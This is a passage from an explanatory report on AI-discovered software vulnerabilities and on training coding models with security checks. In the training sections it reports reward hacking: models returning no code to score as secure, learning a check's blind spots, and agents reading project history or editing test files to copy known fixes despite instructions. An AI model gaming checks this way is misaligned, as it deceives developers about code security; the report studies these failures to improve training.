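The share of reports confirmed as real, 94%, also slightly overstates the model's accuracy. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. Still, security firms reproduced thousands of these flaws, so most are probably real. The number of patches is low because people have to read and check each report, then write and test a repair, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

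In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average over those 75 leaves out every flaw still waiting for a patch. That average has the same bias as the average lifetime of young bugs, so the true figure must be considerably longer.

Organisations with paid staff do much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed its 271 in a single release. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 in a separate security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects depend on volunteers. The Linux kernel is in between because it has many paid developers but also receives many reports. According to TechSpot, these rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day within two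 years. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May.

Many of the reports are duplicates, because people using the same models find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The kernel's security team has brought in more maintainers and now asks anyone who reports a flaw to include a draft patch.

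AI can also write the patch, though not yet reliably. *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* describes an experiment in which a model gave Kroah-Hartman 60 problems with fixes, and about a third were wrong. His later slides report that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. Worse, Mierczuk and colleagues saw patches that passed their tests without removing the cause of the flaw. Such a patch would be recorded as a fixing commit, ending the flaw's measured lifetime while the flaw remained.

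Sorting the reports may be easier to automate. Alsawaf's analysis of 481 CVEs cost about $192, or 40 cents each, although the models made mistakes that only the repeated checks caught.

Code lifetime includes the wait between discovery and fix, which was short enough to ignore in older software. But if a flaw waits two years in a queue of AI-generated reports, that wait may be most of its lifetime. Discovery could then become much faster without much change in code lifetimes. For training, the date of discovery matters, not the date of the fix, because an AI developer doesn't need to wait for anyone to fix a flaw that its own model has found.

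### Attackers have the same tools

People who want to attack software can search it too, and they have no reason to report what they find. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason, but other models can also find vulnerabilities. TechSpot credits GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. The security startup AISLE, according to Epoch AI, reports that even some small open models recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out for you is a good deal easier than finding it among millions of lines.)

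Kroah-Hartman's slides give the average time before attackers exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, 32 in 2020, 5 in 2024 and −7 in 2026. The negative number presumably means that attacks now begin, on average, a week before the flaw or its repair becomes public. Such an average covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers find the typical flaw before its maintainers do.

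Published fixes also help attackers by showing them where the flaws were. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to build attacks on Firefox using flaws that Mozilla had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Each extra patch in 2026 therefore protects people who update quickly but increases the risk to those who don't.

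### Proving that a flaw is absent

Formal verification can show that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which a search that finds nothing can't do. Someone states a property precisely, such as that the program never writes outside its memory, and then writes a mathematical proof that the property holds for every input the proof covers. A computer checks each step. If the program has a flaw of that kind, the proof can't succeed, and the attempt often shows where the problem is.

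The difficulty in formally verifying software has always been the amount of work. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. An AI model could do much of that work, and nobody would have to trust the model's reasoning because a computer checks each step of the proof.

A library with such a proof isn't necessarily secure, however. Suppose someone proves that a few test programs built from the library, each running one task at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each of those conditions leaves a gap:

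- A longer input might still cause an error. A proof for video files of up to 100 kilobytes would have missed the FFmpeg flaw, because 65,536 slices don't fit into so small a file.
- A program that runs several tasks at once could have a race condition.
- Another program might call the library in ways that the test programs don't.
- Flaws other than memory errors remain possible. OpenClaw's plug-in broke no rule about memory when it let strangers in, and neither does `find_orders` when it pastes a name into a command.

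In principle, people can also prove other properties, for example that text from a visitor never becomes part of an SQL command. But they have to think of the property first. To rule out the OpenClaw flaw this way, someone would have had to write down what an empty list of users should mean, and anyone who did that would probably have written the code correctly.

For code within its limits, though, a proof is better than any search. If the proof is complete at release and repeated whenever the code changes, the kind of flaw it rules out never has time to lie hidden. If AI makes such proofs easy enough for everyday use, memory errors in C code could become rare among new flaws. These errors account for many of the long-lived flaws in the historical record.

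### What data would show that new flaws surface sooner

Showing that discovery is getting faster requires comparing code written at different times and observed at the same age. More CVEs, or bugs found at a younger age, are not enough, because both also depend on how hard people search the backlog and how fast the amount of code is growing.

One way is to compare the first and second years after code is written. If people find flaws at a constant rate *r*, then

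flaws found in the second year / flaws found in the first year = exp(−*r*)

At the old rate of 0.243 per year, the ratio is 0.78, so if people found 100 flaws in the first year, they would find 78 in the second. At three times that rate, they would find only 48, because fewer would remain. Researchers can calculate this ratio without knowing how many flaws there were to begin with. Real discovery is faster in the first weeks than the formula assumes, so researchers should compare the ratio for new code with the ratio for older code from the same project. For code from 2026, that will be possible by the end of 2028. A burst of searching in the second year would still spoil the comparison, and Kroah-Hartman's 18 months of clearing up run into early 2028.

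A quicker method is to use an AI model to estimate what share of flaws people find within a year. Researchers could run a strong model over the code that a project added in 2022, as it stood a year later. If people had found 20 flaws in that year and the model finds another 60, people had found at most a quarter of the total. The researchers could then repeat the test on code from 2025. If people had found 40 flaws within a year and the model finds another 40, the share has doubled to a half. Using the same model both times would make the comparison fair, as long as it hasn't learned the older flaws from public records during training.

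Such a count still leaves out flaws that the model can't find. Researchers can roughly estimate how many there are from the overlap between independent searches, the same method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If one team finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80, so about 20 remain. Teams that use similar models will tend to find and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The many duplicate reports about Linux therefore don't mean that it has few flaws left to find.

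Anthropic could provide some of the missing data. Its ledger records when a model found each flaw, but not when the flaw entered the code. If Anthropic added the commit that introduced each flaw, several thousand confirmed flaws would form the largest set of AI discoveries with known ages, and anyone could check how many were in code less than a year old.

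## Training experiments: which security flaws can be corrected before they surface

An AI developer can learn from flaws that people find in deployed code, but it would be better to correct a model's mistakes before any of its code ships. That requires an automated security check that can run during training. Several research groups built such checks in 2025 and 2026. The models they trained nearly always got better at passing the check, but some wrote code that was hardly more secure than before.

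### How a vulnerable function earns full marks

Suppose a coding agent in training attempts `find_orders` eight times. Five attempts paste the customer's name into the SQL command, three use a placeholder, and all eight pass the functional tests. A widely used training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares the attempts with one another. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, give its central formula:

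advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Here every attempt earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The result would be worse if one of the five vulnerable attempts also contained a typing error and crashed. The other seven would then each get an advantage of +0.38, so training would reinforce the four vulnerable ones as strongly as the three secure ones.

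A security check changes this. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, used this reward, where security is either 1 or 0:

reward = 0.5 × share of functional tests passed + 0.5 × security

If all eight attempts work, the vulnerable ones now get a reward of 0.5 and the secure ones get 1. Their advantages are −0.77 and +1.29, so training makes the model more likely to use the placeholder. But a program that does nothing also gets 0.5, because code that never queries the database can't leak it.

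### A new model every few weeks

Without a security check, the vulnerable version ships and the developer has to wait until somebody finds the flaw. New models come out much faster than such flaws are found. AI companies publish a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major model. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

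Suppose Sonnet 5 left out a bounds check on its first day, and the flaw follows the earlier curve for C and C++ vulnerabilities:

| Release in 2026 | Days after Sonnet 5 | Chance that the flaw has surfaced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 1.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63 | 4.1% |

Even these chances are too high for training purposes, because Anthropic must have finished most of the training well before each release.

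Sonnet, Opus and Fable are separate lines of models, so it is fairer to compare two models from the same line. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, less than three months before Fable 5.1. At that pace, at least 16 successors would appear during the average lifetime of 1,501 days.

Frequent releases also help, because a developer can provide a corrected model within months of somebody finding the flaw. Almost all of the delay is in discovery, so the useful question is whether the developer can find its model's mistakes before users, researchers or attackers do.

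### Six ways to look for flaws without waiting

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How vulnerable code could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Known patterns, such as pasted SQL | Types of flaw that have no rule | Rearrange the code so that the pattern no longer matches |
| Exploit tests | Any flaw that the attacks trigger | Attacks that nobody wrote | Block only the attacks in the test |
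| Fuzzing | Crashes and memory errors | Wrong permissions, very rare inputs | Suppress errors so that nothing crashes |
| Review by another model | Flaws that take some understanding to see | Mistakes that both models make | Look safe to the reviewer |
| Past human vulnerabilities | Mistakes that people have made and found | Mistakes that nobody has found | Recall or look up the published fix |
| Re-audit by a newer model | Flaws that nobody knew about when the code was written | Flaws that the newer model can't see either | Contain only flaws that the auditor overlooks |

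The main advantage of static analysis is speed. By scanning in batches, Liu and colleagues could check thousands of pieces of code in under a minute. But their analyser, Amazon's CodeGuru, has only 131 documented detectors for Python, while the CWE list has 943 entries. Le and colleagues tested another analyser, CodeQL, on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks with both functional and security tests. It flagged only 34% of the vulnerable cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the safe ones.

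Useless code can also easily pass a scanner. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-examined three older methods for making models write secure code. Static analysers had overestimated the security of the resulting code by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37% to 60% of the supposedly secure programs didn't work.

A language model can review code that no scanner has a rule for, but it raises many false alarms. When GPT-5.2 read the source code in the CWEval test, it flagged 72% of the vulnerable cases and 50% of the safe ones. The 50% may slightly overstate its false alarms, because the labels come from individual tests and a reviewer that reads the whole program may object to something else in it. When the model read a record of what the program had done under attack, it caught almost every vulnerable case but still flagged 24% of the safe ones.

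A different model used as the reviewer may still have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models received identical requests for scripts that send email, watch folders or collect web pages. They made largely the same mistakes, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model.

Review by a second model can help. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had a second model review code from four Claude models, then passed its comments and the scanner results back for repair. Scanner findings fell by 57% on average, but 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding.

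Fuzzing is limited because it mostly detects crashes. Le and colleagues ran vulnerable programs on inputs already known to expose their flaws. Checking only for crashes caught 68% of the cases, and adding 21 detectors for other effects, such as leaked data, raised this to 97%. A fuzzer would catch less than 68% on the same programs because it would first have to find the inputs.

### Tests from old vulnerabilities

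*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built training tasks from 679 past human-made security flaws in 344 open-source projects. For each task, the researchers removed the feature that had contained the flaw and wrote a request to rebuild it that didn't mention the danger. An AI model then wrote attacks to serve as tests, and the researchers kept a set of attacks only if it distinguished the old vulnerable version from the repaired one.

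Such tests have to accept any secure solution. If the original program kept users who weren't logged in from opening a page by sending them to the login screen, a test may require that redirect and reject a program that shows an error message instead. The projects' own tests rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, mostly for this kind of reason. Wang and colleagues' tests, which checked only whether the attack succeeded, rejected 2.8%.

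Both sets of tests caught over 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but that figure overstates how well they detect flaws. Wang and colleagues counted a solution as secure if it passed both sets, so a flaw that neither set tested for was never counted as a miss.

A bigger problem is that the correct solutions are public. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs of SusVibes, the earlier test built from past vulnerabilities. Agents in these runs could access the internet and the project's history. In 16% of the runs, the agent found and used the original solution, although it had been told not to. For one model, the share was 40%.

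Similar cheating happens in ordinary training. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, until the developers blocked both. An agent that copies an old repair earns the full security reward without learning to write secure code. Wang and colleagues therefore deleted the history, removed installed copies of the solution and added the security tests only after the agent had finished.

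### Better scores, same vulnerabilities

Le and colleagues measured how much a feedback signal can improve when the code does not. GPT-5.4 mini wrote solutions to the CWEval tasks and then revised them over five rounds, using one of four signals as feedback. The researchers kept CWEval's own tests hidden from the model and used them only for grading.

| Feedback | Gain according to the signal | Gain in working, secure code |
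|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model reads the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
| A model writes the tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

A developer who watched only the middle column would have thought that all four were working.

In FALCON, the researchers' own system, one model writes attacks but doesn't decide what should happen. The system runs each attack in isolation, records the result, and uses fixed rules to check for signs of damage. A model judges any unclear cases. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 mini both wrote the attacks and judged the unclear cases. The system also throws out attacks that don't demonstrate a flaw in the program, for example because the attack script opened the secret file itself instead of making the program do it.

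The gains were much smaller in real code bases. On SusVibes, FALCON's feedback raised the share of working, secure solutions by three to five percentage points, and even with feedback GPT-5.4 reached only 25%. The CWEval tasks are short, which makes it easier to attack the right part of the program.

### Four training experiments

Feedback during revision improves one program at a time. To change what a model writes by default, researchers have to train it.

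Liu and colleagues trained their PurpCode models in two stages. In the first, a model learned to recall written security rules before answering. The second was reinforcement learning, in which CodeGuru checked whether the model's code was secure. At first, the model learned to answer without any code, which always counted as secure. The researchers then gave the full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal, reasoning that refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

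Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the scanner with a model they had trained to recognise vulnerable code. It caught 81% of the vulnerable samples in four test sets, but 41% of the samples it flagged were not vulnerable. The researchers used no functional tests in training because writing them for 24,000 tasks would have cost too much. Instead, the reward was higher for code with about the same length and structure as the model's original answer.

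| | PurpCode (14 billion parameters) | Wu and colleagues (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to a scanner, CyberSecEval | 64.9% → 76.6% | 61.5% → 69.4% |
| Working and secure when run, CWEval | 48.0% → 52.0% | 32.9% → 34.3% |
| Correct on ordinary tasks, HumanEval+ | 79.9% → 82.4% | 79.9% → 82.7% |
| Correct on ordinary tasks, MBPP+ | 68.5% → 66.4% | 65.0% → 67.5% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. The two CWEval results aren't comparable with each other, since Liu and colleagues used only the Python tasks.)

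Both methods reduce correctness on ordinary tasks little or not at all. But on CWEval, where the code has to run, the gain nearly disappears. PurpCode's CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks, so an increase from 48% to 52% would be one extra task. On CodeLMSec, which uses a scanner to grade the code, the same model rose from 39.6% to 98.4%.

When Liu and colleagues applied an older method, SafeCoder, to the same starting model, the gap was even larger. The resulting model scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, but its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%. It also solved far fewer ordinary programming tasks, with its HumanEval+ score falling from 79.9% to 48.8%. A developer that judged SafeCoder by a scanner alone would have adopted it and ended up with a model that was much worse at programming.

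Le and colleagues compared different rewards directly. They trained two small models with GRPO and the half-and-half reward from above, and changed only how they measured security:

| Security reward | Working and secure, 3 billion parameters | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analysis and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
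| FALCON and one of the others | 52.0% to 57.3% | 70.9% to 77.3% |

Every model earned more reward as training went on. But when the reward came from static analysis alone or the learned model alone, the smaller model improved on the hidden tests and then got worse, because it had started to learn the weaknesses of the check. Combining the two weak checks didn't help, which suggests that many imperfect signals don't necessarily add up to a good one.

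FALCON also has loopholes. During training, Le and colleagues withheld the security reward only if a fixed rule detected damage. A program still got the full reward if the result was unclear or every attack failed to run properly. They chose this because punishing correct code would teach the model to be overcautious. They also reused attacks prepared in advance, and they warn that a model may specialise in resisting those.

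Wang and colleagues used their 679 tasks differently. They collected solutions by a DeepSeek model that passed both the functional and the security tests, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate them:

| Result on new tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works, Python | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| Works and is secure, Python | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Works, JavaScript and TypeScript | 12.2% | 36.6% |
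| Works and is secure, JavaScript and TypeScript | 0% | 8.5% |

After training, the model wrote working code more often, and a larger share of that code was secure. But the share of Python tasks that ended in working but vulnerable code also rose, from 10.8% to 22.0%. If developers ship whatever works, this training would put more latent vulnerabilities into use, at least for a model this weak.

### Flaws that were not in the training data

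A model that has learned to avoid only the flaws in its training tasks will be of limited use, since nobody can write a task for every flaw. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trained models on C and C++ code with 110 CWE types and tested them on 40 types from a CodeQL benchmark. With CodeLlama-7B, ordinary fine-tuning on repaired code increased the number of vulnerabilities from 30 to over 50. Training in which the model competed against its own earlier mistakes reduced it to 27.

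That gain is small, and a scanner did the grading. The paper presents the 40 types as new to the model, but the model was trained on 110 types and then tested on every type in the benchmark, so some types probably appeared in both.

*RESCUE* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, although it gives a model security advice to read instead of training it. The advice improved results by an average of 3.9 points on types of flaw it didn't cover. One explanation is that types overlap. The CWE list has several entries for buffer overflows, and a bounds check prevents most of them. PurpCode's training also carried over from Python to other languages, including C, Java and Rust.

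The flaws in all of these experiments were new to the model but already known to the people who wrote the tests. The results are evidence that what a model learns about one type of flaw carries over to related types. They don't show whether it carries over to kinds of mistake that nobody has recognised yet, and it is hard to see how an experiment could test that.

### What is known about commercial models

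The experiments used small models, and large AI companies may have better methods. Their public documents help little here because "security" in them often means protection against misuse. Anthropic describes safeguards that prevent Fable 5.1 from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes new training that makes the model harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules). Neither measure would make a model more likely to use a placeholder in `find_orders`.

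Outside tests do suggest that newer commercial models write more secure code. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports results from Endor Labs' test, which requires an agent to add features to real projects. The last column below is the difference between the other two:

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
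| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |

Of GPT-6 Astra's working solutions, 42% were secure, compared with 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra produced working, vulnerable code in just as many tasks as Sol, because it solved more tasks overall. Fable 5.1 has the best score in the table, but its working code was secure no more often than Opus 5's.

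The results don't show whether security training was responsible. A model may also make fewer security mistakes because it is better at programming in general or has memorized the published fix. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Endor Labs leaves tasks with signs of such recall out of the score and keeps them as traps.

### Auditing an older model's code with a newer one

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, can find previously unknown flaws without a person guiding each step. A developer could use such a model to search code that an older model wrote. Unlike the other signals, this one doesn't require anyone to know in advance what to look for.

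If an audit takes place *t* days after the code was written and finds a share *q* of the flaws that are still latent, then

share known = 1 − (1 − *q*) · exp(−*t* / 1501)

If the newer model arrives after 90 days and finds half of the remaining flaws, the developer will know of 53% of all the flaws, compared with 5.8% without the audit. Natural discovery would take 3.1 years to reach the same share. The value of *q*, the share of remaining flaws an audit finds, is unknown for AI-written code, but even an audit that finds one in ten would save about five months.

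The developer can do this without access to its customers' code by asking the old model to write thousands of programs and then auditing them. It would also know for certain that the model wrote them. These programs would reveal the model's habits, but not the mistakes that depend on a particular customer's software.

Old code can't change to evade a newer auditor. But if the developer uses the auditor's verdicts as a reward, the next model could learn to write flaws that the auditor misses, as Le and colleagues' small model did with weaker checks. Checking the code with a second auditor that isn't used in training would at least reveal this.

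### One model, many copies

The argument for worrying about the delay assumed that one model can repeat the same flaw in many unrelated projects. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,050 programs written by six models. It scored how consistently each model produced the same flaw when it wrote the same feature, using two scanners to detect flaws. Average scores ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. For account registration, four of the six models scored 100%.

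Flaws also carried over between kinds of application, for instance from blogs to online shops. For every model, this score was higher than the one for repetition within a single kind. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that the flaws come from general coding habits. (The other kinds together offer more programs to match against, which may explain part of the difference.)

Training is the right place to correct flaws that come from a model's habits, but training on clean tasks may not stop a model from copying flaws in the surrounding code. The evidence on copying is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that showing six models a vulnerable function barely increased the number of vulnerabilities they wrote, and the increase could have been chance. Sun and colleagues found a large effect when coding agents worked in C and C++ projects that contained closely similar code.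 Both results can be true if models copy more when the project contains similar code to work from. To train against copying, a developer would have to include vulnerable code bases in the training tasks.

Repetition also makes a flaw easier to discover. If *n* projects contain the same flaw and people find each copy independently at the old rate, then

mean time to the first discovery = 1501 / *n* days

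This is five months for ten copies and 15 days for 100. So the most widespread habits could be discovered first, soon enough to correct the next model.

The formula is too optimistic. It holds only if people search all 100 projects as hard as they searched Linux or Firefox, but many AI-written programs are small or private. The copies also aren't independent, because a flaw that needs a very rare input in one project needs one in every project. Somebody also has to notice that the case is part of a pattern, which is difficult if the AI labels are missing. Kordonsky and colleagues' evidence covers only flaws that scanners detect, so it doesn't show that models repeat obscure flaws equally often.

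Once one copy is public, attackers can also look for the same pattern in projects that haven't repaired theirs.

### Is the argument right?

Training can correct a flaw even if the developer doesn't know about that particular flaw, so the weakest premise is that it can correct only flaws known at the time. An exploit test for SQL injection works on newly written programs, and most vulnerabilities that people find belong to classes that security specialists named long ago. All 679 past vulnerabilities in Wang and colleagues' study fit into 177 existing CWE types.

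But a well-known class of flaw can still lack a test that catches it. The 19-year-old leak in Linux's netfilter was a familiar kind of counting error, yet an ordinary test would have missed it. Models also keep writing some flaws that are easy to detect. Log injection is old and well documented, and Veracode's scanner can find it in seconds, but models pass only about 13% of Veracode's tasks for it. Flaws like this are known early enough to train against, so model developers either haven't done so or haven't succeeded.

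The argument that some flaws can't be corrected until an attacker finds them is strongest for flaws in a program's design. In OpenClaw's Synology plug-in, an empty list of permitted users let everybody in. No general attack could have shown that this was wrong, since in another program an empty list might reasonably mean "no restrictions". A good reviewer, human or AI, could have asked what the owner intended. Such flaws are harder to train against because they depend on the owner's intent, but training could still correct them before an attacker finds them.

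Human programmers also usually learn of a mistake years later, if at all, and the studies of OpenBSD and Firefox found no steady improvement in newly written code. For a single flaw, it is fair to say that AI changes nothing. But all copies of a model share the same habits, so an uncorrected mistake does more damage than one person's. A successful correction, unlike a training course for programmers, also reaches every user of the next model.

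### Which flaws training can reach in time

How long a correction has to wait depends on what it takes to recognise the flaw:

| When training can correct it | What recognition requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At once | An existing check that reliably exposes the flaw | `find_orders`, which an exploit test catches in seconds |
| After a re-audit | A model or person who reads the code closely and works out what could go wrong | FFmpeg's confusion of slice 65,535 with "no slice", as the code stood from 2010 |
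| Only after discovery | A fact that nobody has, or a change that hasn't happened yet | The same FFmpeg mistake as it stood in 2003, before other code made it exploitable |

Most of the flaws in the controlled experiments belong in the top row, because the researchers could test for them immediately. Many of the long-lived flaws in older software probably belong in the middle row. Claude Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw by reading code that had been public for 16 years, so finding it required a sufficiently capable reader but no new information.

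The bottom row is the hardest to estimate. In 2003, a careful reviewer might have called FFmpeg's table untidy, but there was no attack to test or harm to measure. The same is true of code that becomes dangerous when another program uses it in a new way.

A flaw can move up the table once an audit has found one example of it. The developer can then write an attack for the flaw and add that attack to the next model's training, as Wang and colleagues did with human mistakes. For a model's own mistakes, this could take one release cycle if the developer runs the audit and the attack tests the effect of the flaw rather than the details of one repair.
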